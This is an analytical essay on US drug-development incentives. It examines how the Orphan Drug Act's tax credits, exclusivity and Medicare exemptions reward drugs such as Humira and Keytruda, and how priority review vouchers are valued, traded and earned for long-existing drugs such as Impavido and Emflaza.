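Biomarkers have since greatly strengthened the case for real subgroups. Lung cancer is common, but the drug Tagrisso treats only tumors with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and this smaller group qualified it for orphan designation. When a drug works only in patients with a particular mutation, its maker has little to gain from selling it to others, so under Yin's model there is no reason to suspect artificial splitting. Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, report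 a rise in orphan designations for such subgroups.

Cancer is also the easiest disease to divide, because doctors can classify a tumor by organ or by any of several genetic features. Physicians at Johns Hopkins University, cited by Bagley and colleagues, argue that a company can fit almost any cancer drug into an orphan category. Gleevec, a leukemia drug, has approval for seven orphan uses. Even if all seven patient groups are medically real, that doesn't show the company needed a subsidy, given what insurers pay for such drugs.

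### Humira's ten approvals

By the end of 2017 the FDA had approved 489 orphan drugs. Of these, 68 (14%) were first approved for a common disease and later for a rare one. The incentives are most likely to be excessive for these drugs, because the company has already paid for the first approval, the most expensive part of development, and shown that the drug is safe enough to sell. The company still gets a tax credit for trials of each added rare use and a separate seven years of exclusivity for that use.

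The most prominent example is Humira, an injected drug that suppresses inflammation. It was the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017, with sales of $18.4 billion.

| Approved | Use | Orphan? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | Rheumatoid arthritis | No |
| October 2005 | Psoriatic arthritis | No |
| July 2006 | Ankylosing spondylitis (arthritis of the spine) | No |
| February 2007 | Crohn's disease in adults | No |
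| January 2008 | Plaque psoriasis | No |
| February 2008 | Juvenile idiopathic arthritis | Yes |
| September 2012 | Ulcerative colitis | No |
| September 2014 | Crohn's disease in children | Yes |
| September 2015 | Hidradenitis suppurativa (a painful skin disease) | Yes |
| June 2016 | Uveitis (inflammation in the eye) | Yes |

Bagley and colleagues used insurance claims to test whether the orphan approvals gave doctors new information. If they did, spending on Humira for the newly approved conditions should have risen afterwards. It hardly changed for juvenile arthritis or childhood Crohn's disease. Doctors could already prescribe Humira off-label to children with Crohn's, and it had been approved for adults with the disease for seven years.

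By contrast, Humira spending on the insurer's patients with the skin disease, hidradenitis suppurativa, rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval, about 1% of the total, to more than $10 million in the following year, or 3.5%. The trials probably helped these patients, although Humira's maker, AbbVie, might have run them without the orphan incentives.

The method is imperfect. Claims do not state why a doctor prescribed a drug, so the researchers inferred the reason from diagnoses in the year before a patient's first prescription. Flat spending could also mean that insurers refused to cover the new use. And a trial can improve treatment without increasing sales, for example by showing which dose a child should take.

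More than 90% of spending on Humira in 2016 was still for common diseases. Chandra writes in *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* that the Act extended patent protection for Humira and similar drugs, but he acknowledges in a footnote that this protection covers only the rare uses. The orphan approvals therefore did little to protect Humira's main business from competition.

### Pure orphan drugs among the best sellers

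A drug can earn a great deal even if it treats only rare diseases. Mooney, Kesselheim and Rome (2025), in *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022*, examined the 100 drugs with the highest US sales in 2022, after rebates. Nineteen were approved only for rare diseases, and another 24 were approved for both rare and more common diseases. The other 57 had no orphan uses.

The 19 pure orphan drugs brought in $45.1 billion, or 7.5% of US spending on prescription drugs. The median drug had about 17,000 users and sales of $1.97 billion. Revlimid, a blood cancer drug, had the highest sales, $8.36 billion from an estimated 71,000 users, or about $117,000 per user.

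None of this requires relabeling, since the diseases meet the legal definition and some patients had few other treatments. The study casts doubt on whether the companies needed help, but it cannot settle the question because it covers only successful drugs, whose sales also have to pay for the failures. Still, 19 rare-disease drugs have reached the top 100, so a company can expect a much larger reward for success than Congress had in mind in 1983.

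### How the orphan label spread to Medicare pricing

Other laws now exempt drugs from price controls based on orphan status. Oregon, for example, bars its drug affordability board from considering drugs with orphan designations. The most expensive exemption is from Medicare price negotiation.

Under the 2022 law, Medicare can select a drug it spends heavily on for negotiation once the drug has been on the market for 7 years, or 11 years if it is a biologic (a drug made from living cells). The law exempted drugs for a single rare disease, and in July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases. Congress also made the 7 or 11 years start at a drug's first approval for a common disease, even if the drug was approved for a rare disease earlier.

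KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) describes how the change affects individual drugs. The FDA first approved Keytruda, Merck's cancer drug, for melanoma as an orphan use in September 2014, and for a common lung cancer 13 months later. Those 13 months no longer count, so Medicare cannot select Keytruda until 2027, a year later than under the old rule. Opdivo, a similar drug from Bristol Myers Squibb, received its first approval for a common disease only three months after its first orphan approval, but its selection is also delayed by a full year because Medicare selects drugs once a year and the new starting date falls just too late for 2026. Darzalex, Johnson & Johnson's blood cancer drug, has several rare uses and no common one, so it is now exempt.

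The CBO first estimated that the change would cost Medicare $4.9 billion from 2025 through 2034. In October 2025 it raised the figure to $8.8 billion because its first estimate had left out Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex. The cost could range from $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending partly on whether Medicare treats different formulations of these drugs as separate products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.

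The wider exemption costs Medicare almost $0.9 billion a year, nearly half of what the orphan tax credit costs the Treasury. Patients pay as well. KFF calculates that a 22% price cut, the average from the first round of negotiations, would save a Medicare patient on Keytruda about $3,300 a year in cost-sharing.

The drug industry's trade association defends the exemption by saying that more than 90% of rare diseases still have no approved treatment. That is a reason to reward future research, but Keytruda's extra year rewards approvals from 2014 and 2015. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) calls the windfall for the three companies unintended. Three Democratic senators introduced a bill in response. A summary of the bill from Senator Peter Welch's office, *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (2025), puts Keytruda's worldwide sales in 2024 at $29.5 billion.

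The new rule may also discourage some useful research. The 2022 law discouraged companies from adding a second rare disease. The 2025 law removed that problem, but a drug such as Darzalex stays exempt only while all its approved uses are rare, so its maker now has a reason not to test it in a common disease.

### The dispute over Firdapse

Splitting also affects how much competition orphan exclusivity prevents. Doctors had used amifampridine for about 30 years to treat two rare neuromuscular diseases, including Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome (LEMS), which causes muscle weakness. After companies ran formal trials and won orphan approval in Europe, its price there rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year, according to Bagley and colleagues.

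In the United States, the FDA approved Catalyst Pharmaceuticals' version, Firdapse, for adults with LEMS and gave it seven years of exclusivity. It then approved Jacobus's version, Ruzurgi, for patients aged 6 to 17. The FDA had long held that exclusivity covers only the approved use, so protection for adults did not block a drug for children. Catalyst sued over the Ruzurgi approval.

In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for Catalyst in *Catalyst v. Becerra*. It held that the Act protected a drug against rivals for the same disease, and that Congress could have limited that protection to the approved use but had not. The FDA withdrew Ruzurgi's approval but continued to apply its own interpretation to other drugs. In February 2025 a second court rejected that interpretation in a case about two versions of the seizure drug diazepam.

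Congress sided with the FDA on February 3, 2026. *Better Late Than Never*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that exclusivity now covers only the approved use within a rare disease, regardless of when the drug was designated or approved. A rival can get the same drug approved for a different group of patients with that disease without showing that its version is better.

The amendment reduces one reward for a narrow label. Under the court's reading, a company could test a drug only in adults and still block rivals from treating children with the same disease. Now it must also win approval for children to get protection there. But several companies could each obtain seven years of exclusivity for different groups within one disease, so the change may produce more exclusivity periods, each narrower. Designation still applies to the whole disease, and the amendment doesn't change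 the tax credit.

### Taking credits back from successful drugs

Officials cannot reliably identify windfalls in advance, so several economists propose recovering the money later. Yin suggests charging a fee once a drug's off-label sales reach a set level. Bagley and colleagues would have companies document their expected revenue when they apply for orphan status, and repay the tax credit if actual revenue is higher. Chandra, one of Bagley's coauthors, would combine repayment with ending orphan exclusivity, leaving the tax credit as the only incentive. He would also regulate the price of a subsidized drug if no competitor appears after its patent expires.

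Japan already has a repayment rule for drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen, roughly $1 million or less. Credits are also easier to take back than exclusivity. The European Union can shorten a very profitable drug's exclusivity from ten years to six, but as of 2019 it had never done so. Bagley and colleagues warn that generic manufacturers need to know well in advance when protection will end, so revoking exclusivity may not bring in competitors for some time.

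Yin notes that a repayment fee triggered by wider sales would give companies less reason to look for new uses of their drugs. Bagley and colleagues reply that if the government recovers only unexpected profits, it should not change the original decision to invest. Identifying unexpected profits requires an honest forecast, but companies would have reason to overstate their costs or understate their likely sales. They could also increase the original credit by assigning unrelated costs to an orphan drug.

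A more basic limitation is that repayment would recover little of the windfall. The two invented projects from the first section each have a $50 million credit and a one-in-ten chance of success. The first needs the credit and would earn $1,500 million if it succeeded. The second does not need the credit and would earn $3,000 million. If a company had to repay its credit when a drug earned more than $2,000 million, the first project would never repay anything, so the rule would not discourage it. The second would repay $50 million one time in ten, so on average it would repay $5 million and keep the other $45 million of its windfall.

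A real rule would recover somewhat more than a tenth, because a drug that succeeds goes through every phase of trials and collects more credit than one that fails early. It would work best for added uses of drugs already on sale, such as Humira, if their trials succeed more often. But to recover the whole windfall from new drugs like the one in the example, the government would have to charge each success ten times its credit. A charge that large would make companies think much harder about whether to accept the credit.

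## How priority review vouchers work and what they are worth

Unlike the orphan tax credit, a company gets a priority review voucher only if the FDA approves its drug. The voucher shortens the FDA's review of a later drug from about ten months to six. Another difference from the tax credit is that the cash usually comes from another company, since a small company with no other drug to speed up can sell its voucher to a large one.

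### The 2006 proposal

*Developing Drugs For Developing Countries* (Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, 2006) proposed the voucher to pay for treatments for diseases such as dengue and leishmaniasis. The FDA already gave priority review to drugs that looked like a real advance. But of the 29 drugs launched in the 1990s that reached $1 billion in annual sales by their fifth year, 15 had gone through the slower standard review. The makers of such drugs would pay well to start selling sooner.

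A rival idea was a voucher that would extend the patent on another drug. Patients who need that drug would then wait longer for a cheap generic, whereas faster review would usually bring them both the brand-name version and the generic sooner.

The proposal valued a voucher at $322 million for a drug in the top tenth by value. Such a drug was worth $2.92 billion, and priority review was a year faster than standard review. A company that discounts future money at 11% a year gains roughly 11% of the drug's value by receiving its returns a year earlier. Ridley and colleagues put the average cost of trials per approved drug, including failures, at $504 million. The orphan credit, then 50%, would pay $252 million of that, and the voucher would more than cover the rest.

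According to Duke University, where the paper's authors worked, a reporter who heard about the paper at a press conference told them that Senator Sam Brownback would be interested. Brownback's amendment became law in 2007 and covered drugs for tropical diseases. Congress added drugs for rare pediatric diseases in 2012 and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016.

Congress did not adopt the whole proposal, which would have made companies give up their patents on the winning drug and find a manufacturer for it. An organization interviewed for GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020) complained that companies have no duty to sell the winning drug at an affordable price. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress.)

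The original calculation would also be less favorable today. The FDA now aims to complete standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six. A four-month gain on the same drug would be worth about $100 million by the 2006 paper's method. The orphan drug tax credit has fallen to 25%.

### One voucher from award to use

A company requests a voucher when it applies for approval of the qualifying drug. The drug itself has to merit priority review, and its active ingredient generally has to be one the FDA has not approved before. For a pediatric voucher, the disease must be rare, and its serious or life-threatening effects must occur mainly in people aged 18 or under. If the FDA approves the drug, it awards the voucher in the approval letter.

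BioMarin won the first pediatric voucher in February 2014 with Vimizim, a treatment for the inherited disease Morquio A syndrome. It sold the voucher to Sanofi in July for $67.5 million. Sanofi and its partner Regeneron used it on Praluent, a cholesterol drug. They applied for approval about three months after Amgen did for a rival drug, Repatha, but the FDA approved Praluent in July 2015, a month before Repatha.

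Vouchers do not expire, and companies can resell them any number of times. The FDA can revoke a pediatric voucher if the drug that earned it is not on the US market within a year. A company that uses a voucher must give the FDA 90 days' notice and pay a fee on top of the ordinary application fee. The extra fee fell from $2,482,446 in fiscal 2025 to just under $2 million in fiscal 2026, according to Lachman Consultants' *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher* (2025). The voucher doesn't lower the standard for approval, so the FDA can still reject a company's drug after the company has spent $200 million on a voucher.

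The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA announced in June 2025, is a separate scheme, and companies cannot sell its vouchers (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

### What four months are worth to a buyer

Ridley attributes a voucher's value to earlier sales, longer effective patent life and an advantage over competitors. A hypothetical example shows how much each might be worth.

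Suppose a drug will bring in $1 billion a year for ten years, and its maker keeps 60% after production and selling costs. The profit is $50 million a month, so starting sales four months earlier earns $200 million sooner. If the patent also expires four months earlier, the company loses $200 million of profit ten years later. At a discount rate of 11%, that loss is worth about $70 million today, which leaves a gain of about $130 million.

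The patent often expires earlier, because US law extends a drug's patent to make up for time lost in review, and a faster review leads to a shorter extension. But the law caps these extensions, so some drugs keep the same expiry date however long the review takes. For those drugs, the company loses no sales at the end of the patent and gains the full $200 million.

A voucher can be worth more if it gets a drug to market before a rival. If doctors get used to the first drug and its sales stay 2% higher for ten years, the company earns another $12 million a year, worth about $70 million today. That brings the total to $270 million. Three companies told GAO that they might use a voucher to reach the market before a rival.

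Real buyers would pay less because the drug might be rejected. A 90% chance of approval reduces $270 million to $243 million. Most drugs also take years to reach their peak sales, which makes a few months' head start worth less than in this example. In an estimate based on US sales of drugs approved from 2007 to 2009, nearly half of a voucher's value comes from earlier sales, a third from market share taken from competitors and less than a quarter from a longer wait for generics.

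These figures are the most a buyer would pay. The buyer can instead accept the standard review, look for a cheaper voucher, or hope that the FDA grants priority review on the drug's merits at no extra cost. One company told GAO that it wanted to know whether a drug would get priority review anyway before deciding whether to use a voucher.

### Prices from 2014 to 2026

Gaffney (2014), in *First Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Goes up for Sale, Fetching $67M*, wrote that perhaps no FDA incentive was used less than priority review vouchers. Thirteen months later, AbbVie paid $350 million for one, which remains the record.

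| Sale | Seller | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | BioMarin | Sanofi | $67.5 million |
| May 2015 | Asklepion | Sanofi | $245 million |
| August 2015 | United Therapeutics | AbbVie | $350 million |
| February 2017 | Sarepta | Gilead | $125 million |
| February 2025 | Zevra | Undisclosed | $150 million |
| Early 2026 | Cyprium | Undisclosed | $205 million |
| October 2026 | Ultragenyx | Undisclosed | $203 million |
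| Autumn 2026 | Egetis | Undisclosed | $190 million |

From February 2017 to September 2019, known voucher prices ranged from $80 million to $130 million. BridgeBio later sold a voucher for $110 million, which Proskauer's *BridgeBio Transaction Reflects Healthy Market for FDA Priority Review Vouchers* treats as a sign of strong demand. Prices then rose to $150–160 million in the first half of 2025 and to around $200 million in 2026. Denali's voucher, for example, sold for $195 million, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*. Even without adjusting for inflation, the 2026 prices are more than 40% below the record.

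Some reported prices are misleading. Novartis paid Pharming only $21.1 million for a voucher, but Pharmaceutical Technology explains that the two companies had agreed on the sale in 2019 as part of a larger license. Other prices never become public. Companies do not have to tell the FDA what they paid, and in 2017 nobody outside the industry knew what had happened to 8 of the 17 vouchers awarded by then, according to RAPS's *As Transparency on Priority Review Vouchers Fades*.

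The company that earns a voucher doesn't always keep all the money. Egetis Therapeutics owes about half its net proceeds from the voucher to the former owners of RTTI. If a deal like that is made before the main trials, it reduces the developer's incentive to finish them, although the prospect of a voucher may also have raised the price the earlier owners could ask for the drug.

### Why more vouchers weaken the reward

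Most buyers see vouchers as interchangeable, so the price depends on the buyer who values one least. Suppose four companies each have a drug ready for review, and faster review would be worth $250 million, $180 million, $120 million and $80 million to them. If only one voucher is for sale, the second-highest bidder drops out at about $180 million, which sets the price. If four are for sale, the last seller can get no more than $80 million, and the other buyers have little reason to pay much more than that.

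In the estimate based on drugs from 2007 to 2009, a voucher's value falls similarly, from more than $200 million if only one is available in a year to possibly less than $100 million if there are four. The FDA awarded one voucher in fiscal 2009, none in the next three years and eight in fiscal 2018, by which time prices had fallen well below their peak.

Extending vouchers to more diseases therefore reduces the reward for those already covered. Ridley made this argument against expanding the tropical disease program, according to PharmExec's *Experts Urge Caution Expansion Drug Development Incentive Program* (2016). A researcher told GAO that letting the other two programs expire might do more for tropical diseases. Ending the pediatric program would have had the largest effect, because by 2019 it had produced most of the vouchers.

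Supply alone cannot explain the recent prices, so demand must have been strong too. The FDA awarded Ultragenyx two vouchers within about a month in 2026, one for Genglycos in August and one for Fayuvi on September 17. Jensen (2026) calls the first sellable in *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*. Even so, Ultragenyx agreed on October 8 to sell the second for $203 million (secwatch.observer, *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash*, 2026). Some of the demand comes from companies with treatments for very common conditions, such as AstraZeneca, which used a voucher when it submitted its blood pressure drug baxdrostat to the FDA in late 2025.

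A company deciding whether to start a project can't know which of these prices it will get. It may also be competing with other voucher winners who responded to the same high price.

### Who pays for a reward with no budget line

Although Congress doesn't appropriate money for each voucher, the program still imposes burdens, some of them on the FDA. Its reviewers have to do the same work in less time, for a drug the agency did not consider urgent. The agency told GAO that 90 days' notice may be too short to free the right staff. It also said that extra fees do not help much, because it cannot hire specialists before it knows which disease the next voucher will involve.

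Other applications may wait longer as a result, although nobody has measured by how much. Any delay is probably small overall, since vouchers accounted for less than 1% of reviews in every year from 2011 through 2018, but it could matter in a specialty with few reviewers. Companies had paid almost $44 million in voucher fees for 16 reviews by September 2019. The FDA does not track what the programs cost it, so it can't tell whether the fees cover that cost.

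Insurers and patients bear a larger cost. In the example, they start paying $1 billion a year for the drug four months early, which comes to $333 million. Patients also get the drug sooner, which Ridley and colleagues assume is worth about half as much to them as to the manufacturer. That assumption may be too generous for many drugs, because a company needs a voucher only if the FDA does not expect its drug to improve significantly on existing treatments. If the patent date stays fixed, insurers also pay the brand price for four extra months in total.

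Much of the value that vouchers create doesn't reach the companies doing neglected research. In the bidding example, four vouchers sell for $80 million each, so the sellers get $320 million. The buyers gain $630 million from faster review and keep $310 million after paying for the vouchers. Some of the buyers' gain comes from taking sales from rivals, which doesn't benefit the public. A cash prize of $80 million per drug would give developers the same reward, but Congress would have to fund it.

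### The lapse, the renewal and ten-year projects

The tropical disease program is permanent, but Congress has usually renewed the pediatric program for about four years at a time. The pediatric program lapsed on December 20, 2024. Companies whose drugs already had the required designation could still earn vouchers if the FDA approved the drugs by September 2026, so awards continued through 2025.

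The House passed a renewal of the rare pediatric disease voucher program in December 2025, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Congress then put the renewal into a government funding law that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026, extending the program to September 2029. By February 2026, the program had awarded 63 vouchers for 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in rare-disease biotechnology companies has increased since the renewal.

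In *Enough Will They-Won't They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs*, Snow and Valentine (2026) write that as the deadline approached, some of their law firm's clients early in development struggled to raise money. Others near the end rushed their applications to get a decision in time, perhaps with less advice from the FDA than usual.

The program's expiry dates hurt early research most. Suppose a company starts a project in 2026 that would take ten years and have a one-in-ten chance of earning a $200 million voucher. Discounted at 11% a year, the voucher is worth about $7 million to the company today. But the program comes up for renewal in 2029 and again in 2033, and if the company thinks each renewal is 70% likely, the value drops to about $3.4 million. For a company one year from a decision, with a 90% chance of approval, the voucher is worth about $162 million, nearly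 50 times as much.

The voucher therefore most encourages companies that have already spent most of what their drug will cost. Making the program permanent would double the voucher's value for the ten-year project in this example, but only to $7 million. The change would add more value for projects four or five years from approval, because they are more likely to succeed and their vouchers are discounted less, but they would still finish after 2029.

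Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers* that the FDA wanted to stop awarding the vouchers, while GAO said it was too early to judge whether the pediatric program worked. By 2019 the FDA had no official position on renewal, and in its fiscal 2027 budget request it asked Congress for a permanent program. In 2020, GAO found that the few studies of the programs showed little or no effect on drug development, although all seven companies it consulted said vouchers had influenced their decisions.

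## Vouchers for drugs that already existed

Congress meant the voucher to pay for new treatments, but under the 2007 law the active ingredient only had to be new to the FDA. A company could earn a voucher without running any trials itself, even if doctors in other countries had used the drug for decades. The FDA doesn't check for use abroad, according to GAO.

Vouchers favor projects close to approval, and an old drug is the extreme case. Suppose a voucher sells for $100 million. If a company spends $10 million collecting existing studies and filing an application, and has an 80% chance of approval, its expected profit is $70 million.

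| Drug | Disease | In use abroad since | FDA approval | Voucher recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coartem | Malaria | 1999 | 2009 | Novartis |
| Impavido | Leishmaniasis | 2002 | 2014 | Knight Therapeutics |
| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 1971 | 2017 | Chemo Research |
| Emflaza | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Decades before approval | 2017 | Marathon |
| Egaten | Fascioliasis (liver fluke) | 1986 | 2019 | Novartis |
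| Lampit | Chagas disease | 1970s | 2020 | Bayer |

All of these except Emflaza earned tropical disease vouchers. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded through 2024. It reports that FDA approval came a median of 8.7 years after a drug's first approval or use in a country where the disease is common (elsewhere the paper gives 9.7). That median seems to cover only drugs with such a history, because seven of the 14 had no clear record of earlier use in those countries.

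### Coartem and Impavido

Novartis received the first voucher for Coartem, a combination of two malaria drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) had put the combination on its list of essential medicines in 2002, five years before vouchers existed, so the voucher cannot have influenced the decision to develop it. Brennan (2017) reports in *Have PRVs Incentivized New Rare or Neglected Disease Research?* that Rachel Cohen of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit drug developer, credits Novartis with keeping Coartem available and affordable. Novartis then used the voucher on an application for another of its drugs, Ilaris, but the FDA rejected the application.

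Critics cite the case of Impavido most often. Its active ingredient, miltefosine, treats leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection spread by sand flies. TDR, a tropical disease research program hosted by the WHO, began developing it for that use with the company Asta Medica in 1995, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008. Paladin's chief executive later sold the company and founded Knight Therapeutics, which took over the drug.

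The FDA approved Impavido in March 2014 based on existing studies. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million, almost 15 times what Paladin had paid for the drug. All the proceeds probably went to Knight's shareholders, according to *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a review by the research group Rethink Priorities.

Patients gained little. Goh and colleagues put the price of a course of miltefosine at about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan. Shortages continued in Asia, where some minimum orders were as high as 200,000 capsules, and the drug's registration reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. David Ridley, who helped invent the voucher, told Gosnell and colleagues that Impavido was the only case he could think of in which most of the voucher's value went to the company rather than to patients.

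### Benznidazole and Emflaza

Roche introduced benznidazole in 1971 for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. Chagas was not on the original list of tropical diseases eligible for vouchers. When the FDA added it in 2015, several parties raced to register the drug. One was Martin Shkreli of KaloBios, a failing biotechnology company, who planned to buy the rights to benznidazole but had not paid for any of its development. Cohen told Brennan that competition for vouchers had also made researchers less willing to share their work.

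Chemo Research won the race for approval in 2017, with DNDi and the Mundo Sano Foundation, a charity, as partners. The partners agreed to spend half the profit from selling the voucher on charitable work, including outreach to pregnant women with Chagas disease. The FDA approved the drug for children, and critics of the voucher program accept that a pediatric version was a real improvement. But US access barely changed. About 300,000 people in the United States have the infection, and the number who obtained benznidazole rose from fewer than 5 a month to 13 a month.

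Emflaza shows the same flaw in the pediatric program. The drug, a steroid called deflazacort, slows Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. It had long been sold in Canada and parts of Europe, and some American families imported it for an average of about $1,200 a year, according to the Daily Herald. The FDA approved Marathon Pharmaceuticals' version on February 9, 2017 (BioCentury's *FDA approves Marathon's corticosteroid for DMD* (2017)). Marathon received a voucher and seven years of orphan exclusivity, and set a list price of $89,000 a year. It expected to collect $54,000 a year after discounts, about 45 times what those families had been paying.

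BioPharma Dive reported that Marathon defended the price partly by citing the trials it had needed for approval. Marathon delayed the launch after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Elijah Cummings objected, and by April it had sold the drug to PTC Therapeutics. Approval gave patients a legal American supply and doctors an official label. Those benefits had some value, but they hardly justified granting both a voucher and a monopoly for a steroid already sold in Canada for about a dollar a pill.

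### Moxidectin and the use of a voucher as collateral

Moxidectin was an old drug too, but only for animals. Vets had used it against parasites since the 1990s, and TDR wanted to develop it into a treatment for river blindness, a disease spread by blackflies, mostly in Africa. In trials, it removed more of the parasite's larvae from patients' skin than the standard drug, ivermectin, and the effect lasted longer. But TDR's commercial partner withdrew in 2011, and TDR could not register the drug without a new partner.

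Medicines Development for Global Health, an Australian nonprofit, took over moxidectin's development. It raised $13 million from the Global Health Investment Fund on the prospect of winning a voucher (Olliaro, Kuesel and colleagues, 2018, *Creative use of the priority review voucher by public and not-for-profit actors*). The money paid for the remaining manufacturing and clinical work and for the FDA application. The FDA approved moxidectin in June 2018, the first new river blindness treatment it had approved in 20 years.

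This is the best evidence that a voucher produced additional research. The paper was written by people who worked for TDR and the nonprofit, which shared the proceeds, so they had an interest in presenting the voucher favorably. Still, a commercial partner had already given up, and investors put in money because of the voucher. The $13 million came near the end of the project, which may have cost more than $50 million. If so, it covered about a quarter of the cost at most.

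Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, may be a second example. According to an unnamed company source, some people in the company wanted to drop the drug after phase II trials for more lucrative projects, and its supporters used the expected value of a voucher to argue for continuing. Others have argued that the voucher more than repaid what the company spent on the drug. Patients have since received about 800,000 courses of it.

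### Approval without a duty to supply

None of these companies had to supply its drug to the people who needed it. FDA approval covers only the United States, and most people with tropical diseases live elsewhere, so a company could earn a voucher without registering its drug in any country where the disease was common.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) and DNDi wrote to Impavido's owners and manufacturers about this in 2014. The two groups asked Knight to disclose what the drug cost to make, sell it at that cost, keep it registered wherever leishmaniasis was endemic and support further trials, although Knight had no legal duty to do any of this.

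*Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) also proposes changing the law to require companies to submit a plan for getting the drug to patients. One drug company suggested to GAO that voucher winners supply their drugs at cost. Three of the organizations GAO interviewed doubted that the FDA had the staff or the legal power to enforce such promises.

Moxidectin's nonprofit developer had meant to use its voucher money to subsidize supply. But the WHO's quality approval process unexpectedly required extensive further trials, and the nonprofit spent the money left after repaying its investors on those. Gosnell and colleagues found that it had not shipped any moxidectin by 2023, five years after FDA approval.

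### The 2017 amendment

Congress tightened the tropical program in 2017. The current text in the U.S. Code, *Priority review to encourage treatments for tropical diseases*, adds two conditions:

- The application must contain at least one new clinical investigation that is essential to approval and that the applicant conducted or sponsored. Studies that only measure how the body absorbs the drug do not count.
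- The applicant must attest that nobody submitted those reports for approval in certain countries before September 27, 2007, the day the voucher program became law. The countries are India, Brazil, Thailand and the members of two international agreements on drug inspection.

The first condition would probably have excluded Impavido, since Knight relied on existing studies. A company can no longer get a voucher by buying an old drug and submitting trials that others ran.

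The second condition is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the reports and not the drug. A drug that has been on sale for 50 years still qualifies if the company runs one new trial that the FDA needs. The date also lets a company whose trials supported an approval in Brazil in 2010 use the same trials to win a voucher today, even though it finished the research without the FDA's reward. The company may have hoped for a voucher when it ran the trials, but the law doesn't require it to show this.

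The new conditions also came too late for Egaten. *Tropical Disease PRV Fix Didn't Stop Novartis From Winning Another* (Brennan, 2019) reports that they apply to applications submitted after September 30, 2017, and that Novartis dated the first part of its application September 21. Novartis submitted the rest in June 2018. It did submit data from more than 20 clinical studies, and it donates the drug through the WHO. Bayer won its voucher for Lampit in 2020, roughly half a century after doctors began using the drug.

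The amendment did not add a requirement to supply the drug, and Doctors Without Borders (2017) complained that it left the program's major flaws in place. The amendment also did not change the pediatric program. Pediatric vouchers require data from studies in children, but the applicant need not have run those studies, so a drug with Emflaza's history could still earn a voucher. Gosnell and colleagues think the problem will mostly disappear for tropical diseases, because companies have probably used up the suitable old drugs.

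### Whether tropical research increased

Some vouchers were windfalls, but the program might still have drawn companies into new research. Three studies of tropical diseases used different methods to test whether it did.

*Association of the Priority Review Voucher With Neglected Tropical Disease Drug* (Jain, Hwang, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) reports that 32 new drugs and vaccines for neglected tropical diseases entered phase I trials from 2000 through 2007, and 34 from 2008 through 2014. Their share of all products entering phase I fell from 1.9% to 1.5%. But the second period was a year shorter, so the annual number rose by about a fifth, from 4.0 to 4.9. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether tropical research would have kept pace with the whole industry without the voucher. The study also left out later-stage trials, where a voucher should matter most.

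*Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (Kerr, Henry and Miller, 2018), a study by three FDA employees, reached a more favorable result. It used a commercial database that includes laboratory projects as well as trials. For tropical diseases with at least 10 million cases a year, developers started an average of 21 projects a year before the program and 53 afterwards. For less common tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12. Compared with other infectious diseases, the increase was statistically significant for the less common tropical diseases but only marginally so for malaria and tuberculosis.

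Kerr and colleagues were cautious about crediting the voucher. Work on other infectious diseases grew too, and they did not fully trust their statistical model. Charities such as the Gates Foundation were also funding the field. Of the 523 projects begun under the program, 85% had failed or had not yet reached human trials.

*The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022) has the most careful design. It uses 13,803 mid- and late-stage trials from 2005 through 2019 to compare diseases that qualified for vouchers with four that did not (heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke). It also compares trials in the main US registry, where a company seeking a voucher would register, with trials in registries elsewhere. If vouchers worked, the number of trials for qualifying diseases, relative to the other four, should have risen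 more in the US registry than elsewhere.

The study estimated an increase of 0.41 trials per disease and registry each year, compared with an average of about 4.7 in its data. The increase is not statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.40 and a margin of error that runs from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 1.2. This makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out an increase of up to about a quarter. For most of the diseases, the study had only two years of data from before the program.

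### Whether pediatric research increased

*Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which do not qualify for vouchers. This is a closer comparison than any in the tropical disease studies, since both groups can get orphan drug benefits. After the program began, the rate at which new pediatric drugs started or completed trials did not change, but more of them moved from phase I to phase II.

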